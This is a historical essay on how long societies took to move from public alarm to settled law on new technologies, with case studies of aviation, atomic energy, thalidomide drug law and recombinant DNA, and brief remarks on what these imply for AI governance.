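# How long past societies took to deliberate and legislate on novel technologies

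## How to measure the time from public alarm to settled law

Since 1945 legislatures have repeatedly had to make rules for technologies that were new, hard to understand and frightening to part of the public, including atomic energy, recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms), research on human embryos, genetically modified crops and the processing of personal data by computers. They are now doing the same for artificial intelligence. Usually somebody raises a warning, a government appoints a committee, the committee reports, and a parliament passes a statute or leaves the matter alone. When a statute does pass, the process takes from about a year to several decades.

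How long a society takes to decide about a new technology matters to anyone who thinks it should decide before the technology fully arrives. Measuring that time requires choosing a start and an end point, and two defensible choices can give durations for the same statute that differ by a factor of more than ten.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The earliest starting point in use is the invention itself. It is fairly easy to date and yields the longest lags, because it includes years when nobody outside a few workshops had reason to care. Rejeski, of the Wilson Center, a policy institute in Washington, put the gap between invention and market in nanotechnology at 10 to 12 years. Measuring from the patent counts all of those years as legislative delay.

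Measurement could also start somewhat later, at the first warning from specialists, when scientists or engineers tell one another that something could go wrong. This starting point suits a critic who wants to show how early action was possible. It is also prone to hindsight bias, because someone turns out to have predicted almost any harm, and people forget the predictions that came to nothing.

The alarm date is the first month in which a warning reached the general press or a legislature. It seems the fairest start for judging the speed of a democracy, since legislators can't act on a danger they haven't heard of. A later possible start is the appointment of an official inquiry, a body that a government or parliament sets up to examine the question. Official deliberation runs from that appointment to the body's report. Ministers have reason to prefer this start because it leaves out any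 delay before the inquiry was appointed.

End points differ just as much. The first binding rule is the first rule on the technology that carries legal penalties. It can be a town ordinance or an agency regulation as well as a statute, so measuring to that point makes government look quick. The passage of a statute is the date that newspapers report. Full application, when authorities can enforce the law's main duties, often comes years later, and it may be the date that matters most to a company deciding what to build next year. Settled law means a statute whose basic scheme is in force and survives the next five years without anyone replacing or suspending it. The five-year threshold is arbitrary, and it means nobody can call a recent statute settled. A statute that survives may also no longer work well, because the devices its drafters had in mind can disappear, and the legal scholar Lyria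 Bennett Moses doubts that technology-neutral wording can keep a statute effective as technology changes.

Interim measures such as a funding condition, a voluntary licence or a moratorium (a temporary halt to a defined activity) can also restrain a technology before any of these end points. A long lag that includes such a measure differs from one with no rules at all.

### Aviation: one statute, several lags

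The Wright brothers made the first powered flight in December 1903. Britain passed its Air Navigation Act in 1920, the Soviet Union began to regulate flying in 1921, and the United States enacted the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. A reader set out this chronology, partly by quoting Wikipedia, in a comment on *Regulatory lags for New Technology* (2013), a set of notes by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. The comment is a weak historical source, but it is good enough to illustrate the calculation. The reader counted from 1903 and got a lag of 17 to 23 years.

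The measured time for American aviation law is shorter if the count starts later. Accidents were already frequent in the exhibition flying of 1910 to 1916. In 1925, President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to investigate, at the urging of aviation leaders who wanted federal safety rules. The board favoured regulation, and Congress passed a law.

| Start of the clock | Date | Time to the Air Commerce Act |
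|---|---|---|
| First powered flight | December 1903 | 22 years 5 months |
| Exhibition flying, with frequent accidents | 1910 | about 16 years |
| Appointment of the presidential board | 1925 | under 17 months |

Histories usually date the board's appointment to September 1925, which would cut the last figure to about eight months, so the well-known "23 years" and a lag of under one year can both describe the same Act.

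Public alarm probably began somewhere in the exhibition years, and dating it would take a search of newspapers and congressional debates. Defenders of Congress will count from 1925 instead, which gives eight months but covers only the last stretch, after the industry had come to want a law. Before that, according to the Wikipedia passage, some opponents distrusted government interference and others wanted to leave flying to the states, so much of the democratic argument happened before the official inquiry opened. Critics of Congress will count from 1903, but the resulting 22 years include a long period with hardly any aircraft to regulate. The Act passes the five-year test for settled law, since Congress didn't replace its scheme until 1938.

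### An early attempt at estimates

Gwern wanted to know how fast Western legislatures respond to new technology, and found that almost nobody had compiled the data. Most research covered industries that were already heavily regulated. One typical result, from 1979, was that car insurance price changes took 21 months in regulated American states and 11 in unregulated ones, which is little help in estimating the response to inventions. So he worked through cases himself. He distinguished "regulatory delay", the time a feasible technology spends waiting for permission, from "regulatory lag", the time between a technology becoming feasible and a rule being made in response. He estimated the lag at more than five years for high-frequency trading (computers buying and selling shares in fractions of a second), more than six for self-driving cars and about thirty for computer hacking.

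The method is to read press reports and legal articles and count the years from a plausible starting date. This is reasonable for notes, but the starting points are inconsistent. High-frequency trading became possible around 1998, grew sharply from 2005 and became controversial after the "flash crash" of May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. In 2013 there was still no US statute, so the lag was at least 15, 8 or 3 years, depending on the starting point. The estimate's own definition starts at feasibility, so the figure should have been 15. For hacking, the end point is unclear. Enthusiasts found out how to cheat the telephone network in the mid-1960s and Congress passed the main American statutes in the mid-1980s, about twenty years later. The estimate of thirty years requires a later end point, perhaps the spread of serious prosecutions, but none is given.

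For self-driving cars, Gwern measured from 2005, when several vehicles finished a driverless race that the Pentagon's research agency had organised, to 2011, when Nevada passed the first law anywhere to address such cars. But the press reports he collected show that Google's representatives approached Nevada legislators in January 2011, so the law passed within a year of the request. As with the Air Commerce Act, the industry had asked for the law, and it told the motor vehicle department to write rules for testing and licensing, which seems more like permission than a reaction to harm. Gwern also noted that the early state laws avoided the hard questions of liability.

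He concluded that response is slow, "on the order of political cycles", and inferred that a rapid advance in AI could run for half a decade or more without meaningful political control. Three cases, chosen by one person and each timed in a different way, can't support such a precise estimate, but they make it hard to believe that legislatures routinely act within months of a technology becoming feasible.

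One reader proposed in a comment that the time taken to regulate consumer drones be measured from the first major military use, or from the year when a civilian could buy, for under $3,000, a drone able to carry out an assassination. Both starting points mark a capability for harm, which may come years before anyone is alarmed.

### What distorts a comparison

High-frequency trading in 2013 was an open case. No statute had passed when observation ended, so only a minimum lag could be measured. Leaving out such cases makes laws seem to pass faster than they do. Suppose that three technologies got a statute after 2, 4 and 6 years, and two others still have none after 10. The average for the first three is 4 years. The median for all five is 6, and it will stay 6 whatever happens to the last two. Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends,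 and their methods can also be used to compare how long statutes took.

A list of famous controversies is a biased sample, because technologies become famous partly by provoking long fights. Statutes that passed quickly and quietly leave little trace, as do alarms that faded before any committee met. It isn't obvious whether such a list overstates or understates the typical time to settled law, since dramatic shocks that produced very fast laws are also memorable.

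Laws can be undone after the date a study uses as its end point. Five weeks after the flash crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, published rules that forced exchanges to pause trading in a share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. Measured to the first binding rule, this was one of the quickest responses on record to a new technology, but the rules were a pilot due to end that December and covered only some shares. A comparison that stops at the first rule, or at the passage of a statute, can therefore count as settled a measure that its makers may soon have to rewrite.

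Calendar time can overstate deliberation because it includes elections, crowded agendas and obstruction. While the European Union was working on a financial markets bill that would have curbed high-frequency trading, a group of exchanges that included Nasdaq, Deutsche Börse and NYSE Euronext, together with public affairs firms they had hired, met British members of the European Parliament at least 49 times about it, according to reports excerpted in Gwern's notes. The British government's panel on the bill had 31 members, of whom 22 came from financial services and 16 had links to high-frequency trading. A timetable would count the panel's months as official deliberation. Some of the time does go into useful work. Karanai Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for actuaries, describes authorities assessing a technology's capabilities, impacts and risks in order to publish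 appropriate rules. A fair measure has to record the months when a body took evidence and drafted separately from the months when a finished report awaited action.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Lawyers call the worry behind these measurements the "pacing problem", which Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, described to ASU News as technology moving faster than governance and regulation (*The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). Two works that discuss the problem both favor fewer statutes, but they give different reasons and propose different alternatives. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology*, argues that fast innovation, near-permanent regulation and a fragmented society make traditional lawmaking on new technology unlikely, and so accepts "soft law" (codes and guidelines without legal penalties)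 as the second-best option. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law journal article, disputes that rapid change calls for equally rapid lawmaking, and would leave most of the work to courts applying general law case by case.

Whether the law kept pace with a technology depends on how fast the technology spread as well as on the lag between public alarm and settled law. A two-year lag may be far too long for a technology that spreads in a few months, even though a twenty-year lag may be harmless for one that takes fifty years to spread.

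The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The social control of technology* (1980) that nobody can predict a technology's social effects early in its development, and that by the time the effects show, the technology is often too deeply embedded in the economy to control easily. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review essay, explains why. An early technology is still changing, and its harms appear only as people build it into products, deploy it and scale it up. The same process makes people depend on the technology, which makes control expensive. On this account, a legislature can act usefully only after it knows enough to write a sensible rule and before firms and users can no longer bear the cost of change, and there may be no such period.

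Collingridge criticised his own dilemma and proposed ways of keeping a technology controllable, as Liebert and Schmidt (2010) point out in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*. They also find that the dilemma contains three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who holds power. It is still often quoted as if it were a law of nature. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, observe that authors cite it far more than they engage with his arguments. They write that he wanted to give society more say over technology, against incumbent interests.

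In an interview with ICDS (2025), an Estonian security think tank, the speaker complained that Americans remember the pacing half of the dilemma and forget the power half, in which companies that have made money from a technology spend it on lobbyists. High-frequency trading fits that description. Aviation fits it differently, if at all, because by 1925 the established industry was lobbying for a safety law, believing that passengers would not trust aircraft without one. An established industry has political influence, which it may use to support or oppose regulation.

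### The objection that law doesn't simply lag

Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, thinks it is misleading to say that law lags behind science and technology. Jasanoff (2007), in *Making Order*, traces the idea to the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in the early twentieth century that connected institutions develop at different speeds, so the slower ones are always out of step with the faster. She suggests the idea feels true because judges justify decisions by appeal to old rules and present new ideas as old ones, whereas scientists win prizes for novelty. Her example is *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, in which the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living organism. The Chief Justice wrote that a legal ruling on patents could no more stop scientists than King Canute could command the tides. Yet the same opinion created a new kind of property,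 with huge consequences for investment and research, and nothing in the text marked this as legal invention. According to the abstract of her *Clarendon Law Lectures 2025-26* at the University of Oxford, law "no less than science" creates the conditions in which people understand their existence and purposes.

Jasanoff's most useful point for measuring lags is that existing laws can govern a new technology. *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay she wrote with two co-authors in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how the United States regulated the products of genetic engineering under existing laws. When officials approved the planting of modified crops, activists sued to enforce an existing requirement to prepare an environmental impact statement. A list of new statutes would omit both the regulation and the lawsuits.

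The related charge, that talk of lag excuses inaction, is easier to find in work close to Jasanoff's than in her own. Slides from a 2018 presentation at the National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, pair the line that science races ahead while society lags behind with the claim that editing of the human germline "is going to happen", and call such talk a self-fulfilling prophecy. Thierer's argument is somewhat similar, since it goes from saying that legislating is difficult to accepting a substitute. Jasanoff herself, according to a Times Higher Education review of her book *The Ethics of Invention*, argues that legal protections usually do arrive after the technology. She is probably objecting to inferring from many particular delays a general rule that law must follow technology.

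Aviation supports her point about existing rules. According to the Wikipedia passage, early American aviation "was not regulated", but Connecticut passed a statute on flying in 1911, and in the same year Britain's Aerial Navigation Act let the Home Secretary close areas to aircraft. The British lag is therefore about eight years instead of 17 when measured to the first binding rule. Pilots were also liable under ordinary law for property they damaged when they came down. The Air Commerce Act supports her larger claim too, since aviation leaders believed that the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal safety standards.

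The idea that law inevitably lags behind technology explains less of the delay in federal aviation rules. The recorded objections to those rules were about who should regulate, and whether anyone should, not about whether law could keep up. The older rules did not prevent frequent accidents through the barnstorming 1920s, so the wait for a national scheme did real harm. Britain had its scheme five or six years before the United States, and pilots in both countries were flying much the same machines, so the pace of the technology can hardly explain the difference.

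## Laws passed soon after a shock: atomic energy in 1946 and drug testing in 1962

A shock is a sudden event, such as a disaster or a weapon's first use, that puts a technology at the top of the political agenda. Two American laws followed a shock unusually fast. President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, 360 days after the bombing of Hiroshima. President John F. Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris drug amendments on 10 October 1962, 87 days after the Washington Post ran a story about thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects abroad. But officials or legislators had worked on the question behind each law for two to three years by the time of the signing, and the shock sped up only the later stages.

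### From Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act

Hardly anyone outside the government knew about the atomic bomb before Truman announced it on 6 August 1945, so the shock and the alarm date coincide. A year earlier, in August 1944, the committee overseeing the Manhattan Project, the secret programme that built the bomb, had set up a group of four to recommend how the government should run atomic research after the war. The later Interim Committee wrote a draft law in July 1945, according to an official history by the Department of Energy. The Army also helped with the drafting, according to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an online reference page by The President and the Bomb.

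On 3 October 1945 Truman urged Congress to act quickly on the May-Johnson bill, named after its sponsors in the House and Senate. It proposed a nine-member commission with a strong military presence and sweeping powers over research. Scientists who broke its secrecy rules would face up to ten years in prison and a fine, which was $100,000 according to the Department of Energy but $10,000 according to the American Physical Society.

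General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, testified for the bill, as did the government's two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. The House committee heard evidence on 9 October and reopened its hearings for one more day on 18 October. Perhaps no group held stronger views on the bill than the scientists who had built the bomb, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, but they were divided. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory, thought the bill acceptable, with some misgivings. Many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories objected because they had put up with military control of research during the war and saw no reason for it in peacetime. They wrote to Congress, lobbied in Washington and went to the newspapers, and some talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a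 showdown, according to TIME's *The Atomic Age*. The House committee began rewriting the bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg blocked it in the Senate with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman withdrew his support before the end of the year.

Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut got the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy, with himself as chairman. It held daily hearings until 20 December 1945, when he introduced his own bill. A transcript at the National Security Archive lists the physicist Edward Condon as the committee's scientific adviser, present when Groves testified. McMahon submitted the committee's report, *Atomic power* (1946), on 19 April. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June and the House on 20 July.

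For the first 58 of the 360 days, Congress had no bill. The fight over May-Johnson and the first Senate hearings took the next 78 days. McMahon's bill then spent 120 days in committee, and the remaining 104 went to floor votes, a conference between the two chambers and the signature. If Congress had passed the draft it received in October, it could have had a law by Christmas. The scientists' campaign delayed legislation by perhaps eight months and led to a substantially different statute.

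### What Congress argued about, and what it left alone

The main argument was over who should control atomic energy. Truman supported civilian control in a letter to McMahon of 1 February 1946 (Truman Library, 1946). He asked for a full-time, all-civilian commission and wanted the government to be the sole owner and producer of fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Groves objected to the small military role and to civilian custody of the weapons. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the U.S. Congress created a commission of five full-time civilians. It required the head of the division for military applications to be a member of the armed forces, but allowed a retired officer to hold the post. It also created a military liaison committee that could refer disputes to the Secretaries of War and the Navy, and through them to the President.

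The scientists did badly on secrecy. They had protested against ten years in prison, and the final Act allowed a death sentence for passing on atomic data with intent to injure the United States. McMahon's original bill was milder, and Groves had complained that its security provisions were weak. In February 1946, the press reported that Canada had uncovered a Soviet spy ring interested in atomic research. This second, smaller shock helped the Army's case, and senators tightened the bill's information section that spring.

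Patents were less contentious because Truman and McMahon both wanted a government monopoly. Congress banned new patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons and revoked existing ones, compensating the owners. It allowed patents for civilian uses, but the new Atomic Energy Commission could require owners to license them at a reasonable royalty.

The text of the Act shows that Congress gave little weight to some other questions. The Act has no provision on radioactive waste. Congress left the Commission to decide whether to build more bombs and how many, with the President's consent required at least once a year. It also made the Commission responsible for both promoting atomic energy and writing its safety standards. Individual members may have raised some of these points, but the Act doesn't resolve them.

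Congress also forbade exchanging information with other countries on industrial uses of atomic energy until it was satisfied that international safeguards worked. This cut off Britain, an ally, and most members did not know that President Roosevelt had signed a paper with Winston Churchill in 1944 promising to continue joint research with the British. More time might not have helped, because the executive was keeping the paper secret.

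### What the 1954 Act undid

Congress expected to revise the Act, and wrote in its first section that nobody could yet determine the effects of civilian atomic energy and that any law would "necessarily be subject to revision from time to time". The Commission had to report to Congress on each practical civilian use, then wait through ninety days of a congressional session before licensing that use. Congress also set up a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives to follow the subject continuously.

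President Dwight Eisenhower signed a revised Atomic Energy Act on 30 August 1954. It removed most of the 1946 Act's controls on industry, allowing private companies to own and run reactors under licence and hold ordinary patents on many civilian inventions. It also let the government share more information with allies. The civilian commission, the government's monopoly on weapons, the secrecy regime and the joint committee all remained. The 1946 Act still counts as settled law under the five-year test because its scheme lasted eight years.

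The 1954 bill went from introduction to signature in 61 days, even though no shock had prompted it. By then the joint committee had eight years' experience and had already held hearings on private atomic power, which suggests that a legislature with standing expertise can move fast without one. The House vote was closer than in 1946, however, at 231 to 154 compared with 265 to 79.

### The Baruch Plan

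The effort to put the bomb under international control went much worse. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a panel led by David Lilienthal proposed an international body to run all dangerous atomic activities. Much of the proposal was Oppenheimer's work. Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised several presidents, presented an altered version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under his plan, an international authority would control all dangerous activities and license and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, countries would stop making bombs and destroy those they had. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no country could use its United Nations veto to escape them.

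The American and Soviet governments disagreed over the order of events. The United States planned to give up its bombs in stages, each after a further step in international control. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapon first, because it didn't want to negotiate while only the United States had the bomb, and it refused to give up its veto. Neither side changed its position in six months. The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

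Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One explanation she reports combines Cold War tension with worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Another is that Moscow saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. On the second view, the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. That treaty came almost 23 years after Hiroshima and required much less than Baruch had proposed.

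Congress wrote the 1946 Act with an international agreement in mind. Any treaty on atomic energy would override conflicting parts of the Act, and the ban on sharing industrial information would end once safeguards existed. No such agreement followed, and the ban lasted until Congress rewrote the law in 1954.

### Thalidomide and a bill that already existed

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal introduced thalidomide in 1957 as a mild sedative, and doctors in 46 countries prescribed it, often for morning sickness. Nobody had tested it on pregnant women. More than 10,000 children were born with severe deformities. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in late November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the deformities and a Sunday newspaper reported his warning.

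Americans were mostly spared, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused since 1960 to clear the drug for sale. Her power to do so came from a 1938 law, which officials had sought since 1933 and which passed after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. Under that law, a company could sell a new drug once a fixed period had passed, unless the FDA objected. Kelsey kept the period from expiring by repeatedly finding the application incomplete. Meanwhile, the manufacturer gave tablets to American doctors as a "trial", and many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

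The well-known three-month lag starts on 15 July 1962, when the Washington Post published Kelsey's story. By the definition given earlier, the American alarm came in May, when the cardiologist Helen Taussig described the German births to a House committee, which makes the lag nearer five months.

Work on the drug law began even earlier, in December 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee opened hearings on drug prices. Witnesses described companies charging many times the cost of production for drugs of doubtful value. In April 1961 Kefauver introduced a bill that would have forced companies to license their patents to competitors and to prove that their drugs worked. By June 1962 his opponents in the Senate, with help from the administration, had stripped out much of it. In early August, after the Post story, Kennedy asked for a stronger bill. The Senate passed one on 23 August, 39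 days after the story ran. The process took 34 months from the first hearing to the signature.

The amendments required a company to show "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug did what its label claimed, and to wait for the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. Researchers had to get consent from the people they tested new drugs on. Manufacturers had to report harmful side effects, and the FDA took over regulating prescription drug advertising.

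Thalidomide worked quite well as a sedative, so an efficacy rule would probably not have kept it off the market. The public was alarmed about safety, and Congress used that alarm to pass an efficacy rule Kefauver had already drafted. Congress did not revive his patent proposals, which he had also drafted earlier. A shock seems to help pass the parts of a pending bill that supporters can plausibly connect with it, and birth defects had no obvious connection to drug prices.

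### Countries with more victims and slower laws

The United States legislated before West Germany, even though West Germany had more thalidomide victims than any other country and the United States had fewer than twenty known cases. The scale of harm therefore did not determine which country acted first.

| Country | Restraint before the new statute | New statute | Time from the German withdrawal | Main duties in force |
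|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1938 Act | October 1962 | over 10 months | from 1962, with old drugs under review into the 1980s |
| Britain | voluntary Committee on Safety of Drugs, 1963 | Medicines Act, October 1968 | 6 years 11 months | September 1971 |
| West Germany | registration law of 1961, tightened in 1964 | drug law, August 1976 | 14 years 9 months | January 1978 |

Britain had no bill ready. Its health ministers appointed the Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963, and manufacturers promised not to market a new medicine without its agreement. The committee had no legal powers, but companies generally complied, which is probably one reason ministers felt no great hurry to legislate. Britain therefore had some control over new medicines during the five-year delay.

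Slow voting can't explain it either. The Attlee government's own Atomic Energy Bill received royal assent on 6 November 1946, 29 days after its second reading in the Commons. Parliament could pass a bill in a month when ministers had one ready and wanted it passed.

West Germany's first general drug law took effect in August 1961, a few months before the thalidomide scandal. It required companies to register medicines but not to prove that they worked. Legislators were probably reluctant to reopen a law they had worked on for so long, and their 1964 amendment required more evidence of testing without creating a full approval system. In January 1965 the European Economic Community adopted a directive that required governments to authorise medicines before sale. West Germany, a member, took another eleven years to put such a system into law. The criminal trial of Grünenthal's managers, which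 ended without a verdict in 1970, may also have reduced the pressure for reform.

### What the shock speeds up, and what the speed costs

In both American cases, the shock got the subject hearing time, led a president to press for a bill and made opposition embarrassing. It did not noticeably speed up drafting. Kefauver took sixteen months to get from his first hearing to a bill, and the atomic planners took eleven months to get from their first postwar committee to a draft. A shock also could not produce agreement between governments with opposed interests, as Baruch found.

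Having a bill drafted before a shock also doesn't guarantee that it will pass. The Interim Committee had its atomic energy bill ready before Hiroshima, but the bill failed within months. Kefauver's drug bill was ready before the thalidomide story broke, and parts of it became law. The obvious difference is that Kefauver had worked in public, so companies, doctors and officials had already made their objections. The atomic planners had worked in secret, so the people most affected first saw the bill when it reached Congress, and the argument began then. Two cases can't establish a rule, particularly since both were chosen because a law passed, and shocks that led to no law are harder to find.

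The atomic case gives mixed evidence on whether speed made the laws worse. Critics in the 1960s charged that the Atomic Energy Commission was lax about radiation, and in the 1970s Congress abolished it and separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The hurry of 1946 is a weak explanation for why the two jobs were joined, because Congress joined them again in 1954, when it had eight years of experience and private reactors were coming.

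Kefauver-Harris allows a cleaner comparison, since one part of the statute was old and another new. The efficacy rule, the older part, had been debated for more than two years. Even so, the FDA didn't define a well-controlled study in regulations until 1970, and its review of drugs already on the market took two decades. By 1984 it had found 2,225 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, with 167 undecided. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the harm from fewer new drugs outweighed the rule's protection. But he was objecting to a policy that Congress had considered at length, and the rule has lasted for more than sixty years.

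The Senate added the consent requirement to the bill on the floor in August 1962, weeks after the Post story. The final law let researchers skip consent when they thought it "not feasible" or against the patient's interests, so the decision stayed with the doctors whose conduct had prompted the rule. The FDA did not narrow this exception until 1966.

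## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1979: a moratorium, guidelines and no federal statute

Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Researchers usually put it into a bacterium, which copies it. In the early 1970s, scientists feared that an altered bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer genes, toxins or antibiotic resistance among people.

The scientists doing recombinant DNA research raised the alarm themselves, though no disaster had happened and none followed. They had halted some experiments and agreed on rules for the rest before Congress had a bill. Congress then spent more than three years on the subject but passed no statute regulating the research.

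### From a telephone call to a worldwide pause

In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. On 28 June one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, as Donald Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). Berg was annoyed but consulted other scientists, some of whom told him that researchers shouldn't do certain experiments until they knew more. He postponed the experiment that autumn, although no rule required him to.

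The technique soon became much easier, and by 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco, could join DNA with a single enzyme. When Boyer described some of this work in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small research meeting in New Hampshire, two participants asked for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the scientists still there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. *Science* published their letter in September, but the discussion was still among specialists.

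The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee, and he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 17 April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for the materials, and some planned the same kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In a public letter, now known as the Berg letter, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early in 1975.

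The committee released the letter at a press conference on 18 July 1974, so July 1974 is the alarm date. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) notes that the biochemist Arthur Kornberg testified to a Senate subcommittee about the social impact of molecular biology in 1968. Recombinant DNA techniques had not yet been invented, so his testimony could not have been a warning about them.

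The letter had no legal force, but scientists everywhere observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The moratorium was probably easier to observe because it covered only some experiments and the signatories promised a meeting within months. They included some of the best-known people in a small field, and they were giving up their own experiments too.

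### Asilomar

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 molecular biologists came, some 90 of them American. Berg had decided the guest list himself. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they filed no stories until the meeting ended.

For most of three days the scientists discussed technical matters and disagreed. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking them to continue the moratorium until the public had a say, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. On the last evening a panel of lawyers explained how courts might treat a scientist whose organism hurt someone. Berg later said the lawyers "put the fear of God into the audience", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an article in the history magazine *Distillations*.

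The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement. It proposed that most work should resume, with stricter containment for experiments that looked riskier, and that researchers should not do the most dangerous experiments. Four or five people voted against it, among them James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter but changed his mind, and Joshua Lederberg, who had said he was worried that such recommendations might become legislation. The next day, a little over seven months after the press conference, the new NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

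### Rules enforced through grants

The advisory committee finished its draft guidelines in December 1975. Fredrickson, who had become director of NIH that summer, had the authority to issue them without a hearing, but he held one in February 1976 because he expected a fight and wanted to be able to defend the result. According to Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, the changes made afterwards were mainly administrative.

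NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They prohibited some experiments and the deliberate release of altered organisms. Other work required one of four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory, to P4, an isolated facility with negative air pressure. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

| From | Measure | Who had to comply | Sanction |
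|---|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | Berg letter | nobody, since it was a request | colleagues' disapproval |
| February 1975 | Asilomar statement as interim rules | federally supported laboratories | possible loss of funding |
| June 1976 | NIH guidelines | researchers with NIH money, and later those with money from other federal agencies | loss of funding |
| January 1979 | revised guidelines | the same groups, with many experiments exempt | loss of funding |

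Companies that paid for their own research did not have to follow the guidelines, though Johnson found that most did. NIH enforced the rules through its grants. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients abroad with recombinant DNA without permission, and NIH penalised him on his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years.

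The guidelines needed revising within six months. NIH had consulted too few experts on infection when drafting them, and such experts thought K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Specialists reviewed the evidence at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, and the advisory committee proposed new rules that September. But NIH had written no procedure for changing the guidelines, and the revision had to go through two public hearings, an environmental assessment and a sceptical review by the staff of Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare.

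The revised guidelines came out in December 1978 and took effect on 2 January 1979. They exempted many experiments, reduced containment for others and set out a procedure for future changes. Califano also added fourteen members to the advisory committee, six of whom weren't biologists. Relaxing the rules had taken two years, compared with sixteen months to write them after Asilomar. Later revisions went faster. By 1982 little remained except a requirement on institutions with NIH money, which the committee voted 17 to 3 to keep mandatory.

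Opponents also used existing law, as they did later against modified crops. In May 1977 the environmental group Friends of the Earth sued under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 to stop all recombinant DNA research, and another plaintiff sued to block a single risk experiment. NIH had issued the guidelines before completing the environmental impact statement the Act required, because it thought the wait could last years. In March 1978 the court in the second suit accepted the finished statement and refused an injunction.

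### The Cambridge review board

The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first elected body to restrain the research. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory in the city, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had long feuded with the university, wanted to ban the research altogether. He and the council held a hearing on 23 June 1976, the day NIH issued its guidelines. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on work at the P3 and P4 levels, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The words "good faith" suggest that the council was relying on Harvard and MIT to cooperate.

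The council also asked the city manager to appoint a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. Some people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but he rejected this in a memo of 6 August (City of Cambridge, 1976). He instead chose residents, including an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun and an engineer. He asked them whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city.

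The residents met twice a week for four months, according to Cambridge Day. They visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between the Nobel prizewinners David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organise Asilomar, and George Wald of Harvard, who opposed the research. On 21 December they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additional safeguards.

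On 7 February 1977 the council turned the recommendations into an ordinance. Even Vellucci voted for it, and The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reported that the vote was unanimous. Institutions had to train their staff and submit a safety manual to a new city biohazards committee. The ordinance was the first legally binding American rule on recombinant DNA, and it came two years and seven months after the alarm date. The board had deliberated for four and a half months, and the council took seven more weeks to legislate.

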